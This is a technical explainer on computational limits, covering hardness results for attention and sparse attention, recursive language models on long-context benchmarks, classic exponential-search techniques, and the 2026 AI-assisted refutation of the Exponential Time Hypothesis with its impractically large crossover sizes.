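In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that the difficulty of approximating attention depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys can get, according to *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026). They considered queries and keys with about log n numbers each. If the size of those numbers grows more slowly than the square root of log n, a method that takes nearly linear time can make the error tiny. If the numbers can reach a large enough multiple of that square root, no method whose running time has an exponent below 2 can do so on every input, again assuming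 SETH.

It was unclear how small an error this second result rules out, so it did not exclude a linear-time method with an error of n⁻¹⁰⁰, which for 1,000 tokens is 10⁻³⁰⁰ and negligible in practice. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, a method that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. In September 2026, Haverbeck and colleagues proved, under SETH, that no method with an exponent below 2 can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

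Approximations that exploit patterns in typical text can be both fast and accurate in practice. These proofs show only that such approximations will fail on some inputs.

The proofs also apply only when the vectors get longer as the text does. Faster attention is possible with vectors of a fixed length. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a method that is nearly linear for vectors of two or three numbers and has an exponent of 4/3 for four or five. The exponent for d numbers is 2 − 2/(k+1), where k is d/2 rounded down. For 128 numbers that is about 1.97, which at a million tokens would save only about a third of the steps even if the constant factors were equal.

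### Finding the most similar documents

A model could also avoid attention altogether, like Mamba, which takes almost linear time. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) therefore looked for a task that one attention unit can do but no faster model or algorithm can.

The document similarity task is to find the most similar pair, or the least similar pair, among n documents. Each document is represented by a vector that has an entry for each keyword on a list, with a 1 if the document contains the keyword and a 0 if it doesn't. The similarity of two documents is the inner product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from 0 for documents with no keywords in common to 1 for documents with identical sets of keywords.

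The proof is easier for the least similar pair. Two documents have a similarity of 0 exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, so a fast method for finding the least similar pair would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier, because if some pair has a similarity of 0, any pair within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum must also have a similarity of 0.

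The proof for the most similar pair has to turn orthogonal vectors into close ones. Karthik and Manurangsi's *On Closest Pair in Euclidean Metric* (2018) does this for two lists of vectors by replacing each digit with five digits. If the original vectors have d digits, an orthogonal pair then differs in exactly 2d positions and every other pair in at least 2d + 2, so checking the closest pair shows whether any original pair was orthogonal. The proof for a single list needs a more complicated construction, which Alman and Yu adapted to documents.

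They also showed how a single attention unit can detect orthogonal vectors. It sets each score to −3 ln n times the inner product, so its exponential is 1 for an orthogonal pair and at most 1/n³ for any other. An extra document with no keywords and a value of zero takes nearly all the weight when no other document is orthogonal. With 1,000 documents, some output is at least about 0.001 if there is an orthogonal pair, and every output is below about 0.00003 if there isn't. A similar construction decides whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold.

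The proof sets a minimum on the total number of steps the whole system takes. A model with a linear-time design could still find the most similar pair by writing and running a program that compares every pair, but the system would then take quadratic time. As with attention, the hard inputs may be unusual. Locality-sensitive hashing finds a similar pair of documents in far fewer than n² steps when that pair is much more similar than the others.

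### Which limits survive the refutation of SETH

All these limits were published as consequences of SETH. Those whose proofs use the orthogonal vectors problem depend only on the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which is still open.

| Result | Task said to need nearly n² steps | Does the orthogonal vectors hypothesis suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | Attention, exactly or with a relative error below 100 per cent | Yes |
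| Alman and Song | Attention with a very small error | Yes |
| Haverbeck and colleagues | Attention with any useful guarantee | Probably |
| Alman and Yu | Finding the least similar documents, even roughly | Yes |
| Alman and Yu | Finding the most similar documents exactly | Yes |
| Alman and Yu | Finding roughly the most similar documents in one list | Probably |

Duman Keles and colleagues start from the orthogonal vectors problem and use SETH only to argue that this problem is hard. After SETH was refuted, Huang and Chen checked Alman and Song's proof and concluded that it also relies on the orthogonal vectors problem, so the refutation does not affect it.

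Haverbeck and colleagues state their result only under SETH. But their proof strengthens Alman and Song's and likewise relies on the difficulty of finding an approximately closest pair of vectors. Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, proved that a version of that problem can be solved in truly subquadratic time if and only if the orthogonal vectors problem can. Their version allows longer vectors than Haverbeck and colleagues use, so someone would still need to confirm that the argument works for shorter vectors.

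Alman and Yu name both hypotheses in their results for the least similar pair and the exact most similar pair. They name only SETH in their theorem about approximately most similar documents in a single list, but they write elsewhere that either hypothesis is enough for their hardness results.

### Sparse attention

Developers already use methods without guarantees. In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention, which computes full attention scores for only some of the earlier tokens. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) describes how the model selects them. A small component called the indexer first scores every earlier token using little computation. The model then applies full attention to the highest-scoring tokens, for example 2,048 out of 128,000.

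The number of full scores now grows linearly with the length of the text, but the number of indexer scores still grows quadratically. For a text of 128,000 tokens, one head computes about 260 million full scores instead of 8.2 billion, while the indexer computes 8.2 billion scores of its own. For a million tokens, the head computes 2 billion and the indexer 500 billion. If an indexer score took a hundredth of the work of a full one, the indexer would do less work than the head at 128,000 tokens and more than twice as much at a million. Sparse attention therefore mainly reduces the constant that multiplies the quadratic growth. Ding reports that it cut DeepSeek's costs for long texts by more than half, with comparable performance on standard tests.

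Haverbeck and colleagues proved under SETH that an indexer cannot always work much faster than by looking at every token. Even after spending any polynomial amount of time organising the keys, it cannot, on every input, pick out a small set of keys that receives a fixed share of the attention in, say, n⁰·⁹⁹ steps per new token, even when such a set exists. Some developers save a constant factor by scoring blocks of tokens instead of single ones, or by reusing one layer's selection in later layers.

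By late 2026 most major developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had adopted sparse attention. Ding lists Zhipu's GLM-5, MiniMax-M3, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A task that separates full and sparse attention

In November 2026 Ding proved, without relying on any hardness hypothesis, that sparse attention can fail at a task that two layers of full attention solve perfectly. The input is a table of N random bits and a coded address, and the task is to return the bit at that address. Each digit of the address is encoded in its own block of bits, and is 1 if the block contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

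Suppose the table is 0, 1, 1, 0, with entries numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the two blocks are 10 and 11. The first block has an odd number of 1s, which gives 1, and the second has an even number, which gives 0. The address is therefore 10, and the answer is the entry there, 1. Changing any bit in either block changes the address, so a model can't ignore any bit. With full attention, the first layer can count the 1s in every block and the second can look up the entry.

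In a model with two layers of sparse attention, each token can read only k others per layer. The first layer can't work out the address, because a token that reads k bits misses most of the blocks. The second layer can't search the whole table once the address is known, because the final token also reads only k others, and each of those carries little information. Selecting which tokens to read doesn't help, even though the indexer scores all of them. Ding shows that when most of the address bits are fixed at random, high-scoring tokens soon fill the k places, so each selection depends on only a few of the remaining bits.

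A two-layer model fails even if k is as large as N⁰·⁹⁹, and its accuracy on random inputs approaches 50 per cent as N grows, no better than guessing. Two layers with k this large could in principle pass information from every token to the output, since k² is far larger than N, but that is not enough to do the calculation. More generally, a model with L layers fails if k grows no faster than N to a fixed power below 1/(L−1).

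Ding also proves that adding layers removes this obstacle, since a sparse model with L layers can solve the task whenever k to the power L−1 is at least N. With k = 2,048, three layers are enough for a table of about 4 million bits, which is longer than a million-token input. The theorem therefore shows that sparse attention can need more layers than full attention, but not that a large model with dozens of layers would fail at this task. Ding explains that proving much stronger limits for four or more layers would require solving a long-standing open problem about circuits.

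Ding also tries to explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones. In Epoch AI's measurements, the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Ding puts it at roughly six by late 2026. Because sparse attention spread over the same period, Ding suggests that it is partly responsible. The theorem does little to support this conjecture, because three layers already solve the task at current input lengths. Ding accepts that differences in computing power and training also matter. The explanation also assumes that the leading closed models do not use sparse attention, but Ding surveyed only the designs of open-weight models.

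### Constant, linear and quadratic tasks

A model can score every pair of tokens and still fail to answer a question about pairs. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests this with tasks whose demands grow at different rates as the input gets longer. In a needle test, the model has to find one phrase or number in a long unrelated text, so the amount of relevant information stays constant as the text grows.

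OOLONG requires the model to use almost every entry in a list. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the entries are questions, such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?", and the model has to work out what type of answer each one needs. It might then have to say whether one type is more common than another. The work grows linearly with the number of entries. In OOLONG-Pairs, which they created from the same material, the model has to list all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the number of pairs to consider grows quadratically.

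GPT-5, a model from 2025, did well on the needle test at every length that fit in its input. It scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG with inputs of 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with inputs of 32,000. The OOLONG-Pairs score, called F1, falls both when the model lists wrong pairs and when it leaves out right ones. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, so lack of room does not explain the low score.

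A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, is a way of running an ordinary model on inputs that are too long or too dense for it. The input stays outside the model, as a variable in a Python program. The model receives only the input's length and a short extract, and writes code to inspect the rest. The code can also call a language model on small pieces of the input, thousands of times, and store the answers. The recursion depth is 0 if the code can't make such calls, and 1 if it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can run code and make calls of their own.

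The table gives scores and average costs per question for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

| System | OOLONG score | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

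Code makes such a difference on OOLONG-Pairs because the condition depends on the type of each entry. As with the witness statements that gave only the colour of a car, a reasoner can classify each entry once and leave the pairing to a program. The number of language judgements then grows linearly, and only the program's steps, which take little compute, grow quadratically. Without calls to another model, the code could only classify entries by keywords, which may be why depth 0 did worse than GPT-5 alone on OOLONG.

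Other ways of managing long inputs did much worse on pairs. An agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read scored 0.1, probably because summaries drop the details of individual entries. Claude Code, a programming agent, scored 6.5 with the input in a file and 0.1 with the input in its prompt, at a cost of $6.75 per question.

An RLM can also cost less than reading everything once. For questions about 1,000 documents, only a few of which mattered, the inputs were 6 to 11 million tokens long. Zhang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5-mini would need $1.50 to $2.75 to read them. The depth-1 RLM answered 91.3 per cent of the questions correctly at an average cost of $0.99, because its code could search for likely documents and skip the rest. The typical RLM run was cheaper than the typical run of the model alone, but costs varied widely, and a few very long runs raised the average.

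### When deeper recursion hurts

Greater depth did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 36 on OOLONG by itself, 48 at depth 1 and 26 at depth 2. Its OOLONG-Pairs score also peaked at depth 1, at 23.1. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made many more programming errors than GPT-5, and that at greater depths the models it called made such errors too.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found a similar pattern in March 2026 with two other open-weight models.

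| Model and test | Alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, needle | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Kimi K2, needle | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

On the needle test, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds alone, 89 at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, it was asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi sometimes returned a line of code instead of an answer.

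Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so a difference of five points could come from a single question. The largest improvement in the table is misleading. Without recursion, DeepSeek scored 0 on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, and Wang notes that it had found the answers. The inputs were at most 65,536 tokens, shorter than in the original study, and Wang did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion had helped GPT-5 most. The results are good evidence that recursion wastes time on a task a model can already do, but weaker evidence about how recursion affects tasks the model can't do.

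Training can make a model better at dividing up its work. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a small Qwen model on short tasks and tested it on longer ones, both as an RLM and on its own. For OOLONG, the training inputs had 32,000 tokens and the test inputs 256,000. For OOLONG-Pairs, the lengths were 8,000 and 32,000, so the test inputs had about 16 times as many pairs. On its own, the model often learned the short tasks faster than the RLM did, but improved less on the long ones. The RLM's results on long tasks rose almost in step with its results on short ones.

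Their explanation is that a longer input leads the RLM to make more calls without making each call harder. On OOLONG, it classified individual entries about as accurately in the long tests as in training. A version that could run code but not call other models also handled longer inputs when a program could do the whole task, such as tracing routes through a network. It did poorly on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, which require understanding each entry. They then trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on simplified practice tasks to produce RLM-27B. On eight difficult benchmarks, RLM-27B scored 26.9 per cent higher on average than the original model in the same RLM setup and used about half as many tokens.

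## Choosing among combinations: subsets, routes and plans

A computer can check all 499,500 pairs of a thousand items in a fraction of a second, but no computer could ever check all of their roughly 10³⁰¹ subsets. Someone packing a suitcase, planning a delivery round or playing chess has to choose among combinations like these. For many such tasks, no known method avoids a running time that grows exponentially with the number of items in the worst case. But good methods can slow the growth, and many inputs are much easier than the worst case.

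### Where exponential growth comes from

Someone packing a suitcase can take or leave each item, so every extra item doubles the number of possible subsets, and n items have 2ⁿ. A driver visiting n cities can choose any of n for the first stop, any of the other n−1 for the next, and so on, which gives n! orders. For 20 cities that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Treating round trips that differ only in starting point or direction as the same trip only divides this total by 40. In chess, if the player to move always has b legal moves, there are bᵈ lines of play over the next d turns, counting both players' turns. With 35 legal moves, a roughly typical number, four turns give about 1.5 million lines and eight turns about 2.3 × 10¹².

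A large number of combinations doesn't make a problem hard by itself. A hundred people can split into 50 pairs in about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways. Suppose only some pairs are willing to work together, and a manager wants to form as many of those pairs as possible. In 1965 Jack Edmonds published a method that finds the answer in polynomial time. According to Recht's *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), Edmonds knew that trying every possibility would also give the right answer, but had no established word for what made his method better, so he called it "good". Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the suitcase or the delivery round.

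### Packing a suitcase

Suppose a suitcase holds 5 kilograms and the traveller gives each item a value. The task is to find the most valuable set of items that fits, which computer scientists call the knapsack problem.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1 kg | 4 | 4 |
| Coat | 2 kg | 7 | 3.5 |
| Tent | 4 kg | 13 | 3.25 |
| Boots | 3 kg | 9 | 3 |

The four items have 16 subsets, nine of which fit in the suitcase, counting the empty subset. The best is the camera and the tent, worth 17. A quick heuristic is to pack the items with the highest value per kilogram first. This selects the camera and the coat, which are worth 11 and leave no room for anything else.

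Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Here the smaller problems have lower weight limits and shorter lists of items. Each entry in the next table is the highest total value possible for a given weight limit.

| Items available | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera, coat | 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
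| Camera, coat, boots | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| All four | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 |

Every entry takes one comparison. For the last entry, leaving the tent out gives 16, the value in the entry above. Packing it gives 13 and leaves 1 kilogram, and the row above shows that the best use of 1 kilogram is worth 4. The total is 17, which is more than 16, so the entry is 17.

The table has 20 entries, so it saves no work for four items. But for 40 items and a 20-kilogram suitcase, it has 800 entries, while there are about 10¹² subsets. The method works well because the weights are small whole numbers. If the traveller weighs everything in grams, the table has 800,000 entries, and each further digit multiplies the number of entries by ten. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, as it does in trial division, and the knapsack problem is still NP-hard.

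### Routes and halves

Dynamic programming also helps with routes. Suppose a driver has left the depot and visited A, B and C, with C last. The best way to continue depends only on which cities remain, so the driver can keep the shorter of the routes A–B–C and B–A–C and forget the other. Doing this for every set of cities and every possible last city takes about n²2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps a second. Trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders at that speed would take 77 years. The method also has to store about 21 million entries for 20 cities and 4.4 × 10¹³ for 40.

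Subset sum is the problem of finding whether some items in a collection add up to a given total, such as whether any of 40 items together weigh exactly 100 kilograms. A method called meeting in the middle divides the items into two halves of 20, each with about a million subsets, and sorts the total weights of the subsets from one half. For each total from the other half, a binary search then checks whether the sorted list contains the weight needed to reach 100 kilograms. This takes about n2^(n/2) steps for n items, or 42 million for 40. The same split turned satisfiability into the orthogonal vectors problem, but sorting doesn't help there.

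### Ruling out many combinations at once

Branch and bound divides the combinations into groups and skips any group that can't contain a better answer than the best found so far. Suppose the traveller has already found the camera and tent, worth 17, and is considering the eight subsets without the tent. If the boots could be cut up, the best choice without the tent would be the camera, the coat and 2 kilograms of boots, worth 4 + 7 + 6 = 17. Keeping the boots whole can't raise that value, so the traveller can skip all eight subsets. On some inputs, these upper limits are too loose to rule out many groups, and the method examines almost every combination.

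Alpha–beta pruning applies a similar idea to games. Suppose White has worked out that one move leads to a level position at worst. White then considers another move, and the first reply White examines wins the queen for nothing. White can reject the move without examining Black's other 34 replies, because Black can do at least as well as taking the queen.

The saving depends on the order in which White examines the moves. If the best move always comes first, the number of final positions to examine falls from bᵈ to about 2b^(d/2) when d is even. For eight turns, that is about 3 million instead of 2.3 × 10¹². If the moves come in random order, the number is roughly b^(3d/4), or about 2 billion. Chess programs therefore examine promising moves first, using heuristics such as trying captures early. A bad guess slows the search, but the answer is always the same as in a full search.

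| Task | Trying everything | Largest size with 10⁹ steps | Better method | Largest size with 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | 2ⁿ | 29 items | Meeting in the middle | 48 items |
| Travelling salesman | n! | 12 cities | Dynamic programming | 21 cities |
| Chess, 35 moves a turn | 35ᵈ | 5 turns | Alpha–beta at best | 10 turns |

All three improved methods still take exponential time. Fortnow reports on the Computational Complexity blog that the best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for subset sum and 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem.

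### Accepting a nearly best answer

A driver may be happy with a route that is slightly longer than the shortest. If going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, a simple method finds a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which takes about n² steps. This network can't be longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from a tour still leaves all the cities connected. Driving every road in the network once in each direction visits every city and covers twice the network's length, and skipping cities already visited doesn't make the trip longer. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a method whose tours are at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

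In the knapsack problem, the traveller can get as close to the best value as they like by using a variant of the table that lists the lightest way to reach each total value. Rounding the values keeps this table small. Guaranteeing 99 per cent of the best value for 40 items takes about 6.4 million steps, and halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps.

Other problems are hard even to approximate. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within 1,000 times the shortest unless P = NP. The proof starts with a road map of n cities. Deciding whether a round trip can visit each city once using only existing roads is NP-hard. Suppose every existing road has length 1 and every missing one has length 1,000n. If such a trip exists, its length is n, and any tour that uses a missing road is more than 1,000 times as long. A method with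 the guarantee would therefore have to find the trip.

Suppose every clause in a satisfiability problem contains three different variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, since a clause fails in only one of the eight settings of its variables. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every clause.

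### Problems with a small parameter

Some problems are hard only when a particular number is large. Suppose a detective has 1,000 witness statements and wants to discard at most ten so that no two of the rest contradict each other. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten statements. But at least one statement in any contradictory pair has to go, so the detective can pick a pair, try discarding each one separately, and repeat this for the contradictions that remain. After ten rounds, this gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

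Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and the method is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the exponential part of the work depends only on a parameter k, here the number of statements to discard. Finding the contradictions still takes 499,500 comparisons. With 2,000 statements, that number quadruples, but the limit of 1,024 combinations stays the same. If the detective may discard 100 statements, however, the limit rises to about 10³⁰ combinations.

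Such a method can help even when k is large. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) describes a standard way to combine it with trying every set of size k, using whichever is faster for each k. Trying every set is faster when nearly all the statements must be discarded, because there are few ways to choose the ones to keep. With the detective's 2ᵏ method, the combination is slowest when about 77 per cent of the statements must be discarded, and it then takes about 1.71ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ.

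### Why SAT solvers succeed on huge formulas and fail on small ones

Engineers who check chip designs or software often turn the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. Modern solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables, even though a million true-or-false variables have 2 to the power of a million possible settings, far too many to try one by one.

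SAT solvers can rule out many settings at once by learning from contradictions. Suppose a formula includes the clauses "not a or b", "not b or c" and "not b or not c". If the solver sets a to true, the first clause forces b to be true, and the other two then require c to be both true and false. The solver traces the contradiction to b and adds a new clause, "not b". This rules out every setting in which b is true, which is half of all settings, even if the formula has thousands of other variables.

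Formulas from real designs often have local structure, since each part of a chip connects to only a few others. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain why this helps. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, searching each group separately means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Real formulas rarely split so cleanly, but even a partial split can help. Counting the solutions is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections are.

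Random formulas have no such structure. When each clause contains three variables picked at random, the difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. If this number is low, almost every formula has many solutions, and the solver soon finds one. If it is very high, contradictions appear after only a few choices. The hardest formulas have about 4.26 clauses per variable, where the share with a solution drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none. A solver may have to set many variables in these formulas before it reaches a contradiction, and the clause it then learns rules out only a few settings, so a formula with several hundred variables can be too hard to solve.

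When a standard clause-learning solver finds that a formula has no solution, it has in effect proved this by combining clauses in a process called resolution. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed that for random formulas of a fixed density above the threshold, the length of the shortest resolution proof almost always grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the solver's running time must too. Their result doesn't depend on any hardness hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to algorithms that work in other ways.

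### Faster methods for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT every clause has at most three variables. A clause with three variables allows seven of their eight settings, so a search that works through whole clauses tries at most seven settings for every three variables. For n variables, that is about 1.913ⁿ settings instead of 2ⁿ. Researchers have since lowered the base much further. The table takes its figures from Cook (2026), *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, and ignores polynomial factors.

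| Method | Steps | Largest n with 10⁹ steps | Largest n with 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 2ⁿ | 29 | 39 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618ⁿ | 43 | 57 |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.334ⁿ | 71 | 95 |
| PPSZ, 1998 | 1.308ⁿ | 77 | 102 |
| Jiang and Cai, 2026 | 1.30703ⁿ | 77 | 103 |

PPSZ, named after its four inventors' initials, goes through the variables in random order. It works out each variable's value from the clauses when it can and picks one at random when it can't. Later researchers proved that it works for all 3-SAT formulas and refined the analysis, but their improvements to the base don't change the number of variables that a billion steps can cover.

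The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would limit this kind of progress if true. It holds that there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The base might fall to 1.1 or 1.01, but it could not get arbitrarily close to 1. The strong version, SETH, holds that for every ε above zero, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm can solve the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. As the clauses get longer, the best possible base would then approach 2, the base for trying every setting.

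Both hypotheses are false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI posted its own refutation in a preprint dated 17 October and announced it on 26 October. For any fixed clause length, the number of steps is at most

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

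apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. However small a constant c someone names, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn, which refutes ETH. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

### How the new algorithms work

Both algorithms count the variable settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Counting is easy when the variables split into separate groups, because you can count the solutions for each group and multiply. Hard formulas don't split this way, so one of OpenAI's methods gradually changes the formula until it nearly splits, counts the solutions to the changed formula and works backwards to the original.

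Dias and Lima illustrate this with two clauses, which we can write as "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses. In four of them y is true, and in the fifth y is false while x and z are true. The clauses share y, so they don't split into independent parts. We replace y in the second clause with the mixture (1−T)y + Tz, treating true as 1 and false as 0. The mixture equals y at T = 0 and z at T = 1, where the second clause becomes "z or z" and no longer involves y. The first clause then has three solutions and the second has one, so together they have 3 × 1 = 3 solutions.

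For other values of T, the clauses no longer have to be true or false, but the same calculation still gives a number, 5 − 2T. Because this is a straight line, we can use its height of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 to calculate its height at T = 0, which is 5, the number we wanted.

For a large formula the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm has to find its height, slope and further rates of change at several values of T. The groups don't separate completely even at those values, so the algorithm also tries every possible value of some summary numbers, such as how many variables in a group are true. Smaller groups are quicker to count but require more of these numbers. OpenAI's construction balances these two effects so that each group is a shrinking fraction of all the variables.

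The bound given above comes from a different method. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which divides the problem among many groups and gives each pair of groups some shared bits on which they must agree. The algorithm then replaces the tests for agreement with a sum of positive and negative terms that are each quick to compute, merges groups, and repeats these steps on the merged problem. Each extra level squares the number of groups the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent, measured per shared bit, by √2.

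This explains the square root in the bound and why the gain is so slow. Squaring the number of groups doubles its logarithm, so the exponent falls in proportion to the square root of the logarithm. Starting from two groups, ten levels divide the exponent by 32 but need 2¹⁰²⁴ groups.

Researchers have since found simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof in November 2026, after using ChatGPT extensively to explore ideas.

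### Crossover sizes

For the new algorithms, the crossover size is far beyond any formula that anyone could write down.

The bound alone suggests this. If its hidden constant were 1, with natural logarithms, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰. The exponent for the older 1.307ⁿ methods is about 0.39n, so the new bound would be better only above about 10⁷⁹ variables. If the constant were 3, Dias and Lima calculate that the bound would improve even on trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. With a constant of 10, that threshold would be about 10³⁵¹⁷ variables.

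Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to ask when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Majdoddin asked at what size the main term of Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier methods, then improved parts of the construction to lower that size.

| Algorithm | Formulas | No gain below |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Any | 2^(10¹⁰) variables |
| OpenAI, sharper version | Any | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
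| Anthropic, as published | One clause per variable | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's changes | One clause per variable | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Anthropic, with Majdoddin's changes | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The figure fell from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to 2⁴²⁰ in only days, but 2⁴²⁰ is still about 10¹²⁶, and it applies to formulas with one clause per variable, which are usually easy. At 4.26 clauses per variable, Majdoddin's figure is 2¹⁰⁷⁶⁶. Majdoddin proved the improvements behind the 2⁴²⁰ figure, but the last row is an estimate.

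Better constants can't close this gap. The method can beat the older ones on general formulas only if its exponent per shared bit falls to around one ten-thousandth. Each level divides the exponent by √2 and squares the number of groups, so this takes 27 levels and turns two groups into 2 to the power of 134 million. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical method would need an exponent that falls much faster as the number of groups rises, and no known construction of this type provides one.

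For someone limited to a billion steps, the older methods therefore raise the limit from 29 variables to about 77, while the algorithms that refuted ETH don't raise it at all.

Algorithms discovered by people can also have large crossover sizes. In 2015 László Babai announced a method for deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, with a much better worst-case bound than any before it. According to the blog post *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai has stressed that the method does not compete with existing programs, which almost always solve the problem very quickly in practice.

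### What survives the refutation

P versus NP is still open, because the new bound is far above any polynomial. The refutation also doesn't speed up subset sum or the travelling salesman problem. Both can be translated into 3-SAT, but Fortnow explains that the translation needs too many variables. For example, if n cities became n² variables, the exponent in the running time could be well below n² but still much larger than the n in dynamic programming's 2ⁿ.

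In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which holds that no algorithm can solve satisfiability for every formula of length L in 2^(L⁰·⁹⁹) steps, even if 0.99 is replaced by any other constant below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis either, since n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n⁰·⁹⁹.

Brunner and colleagues show that many of the limits derived from ETH follow from SH with a slightly smaller exponent, and they contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". For example, a known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a travelling salesman problem with about s² cities on a flat map. An algorithm that took 2^(N⁰·⁴) steps for N cities would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s⁰·⁸) steps, which SH rules out. ETH implied that the exponent must grow at least as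 fast as √N, while SH implies that it can't grow as slowly as N^c for any fixed c below ½.

Some limits on approximation also still hold if SH is true. For some fixed fraction, no algorithm can reliably tell formulas with a solution from formulas where at least that fraction of the clauses must fail, even in 2^(m⁰·⁹⁹) steps for m clauses. But SH can't replace ETH everywhere, because it is too coarse to separate a problem that needs about 2ᵏ steps from one that needs about 2^(k log k), as ETH could.

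Alman and Vassilevska Williams had proposed that satisfying as many clauses as possible takes exponential time even when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. Majdoddin points out that the new methods that refute ETH also refute this hypothesis, because they can count how many settings of the variables satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j.

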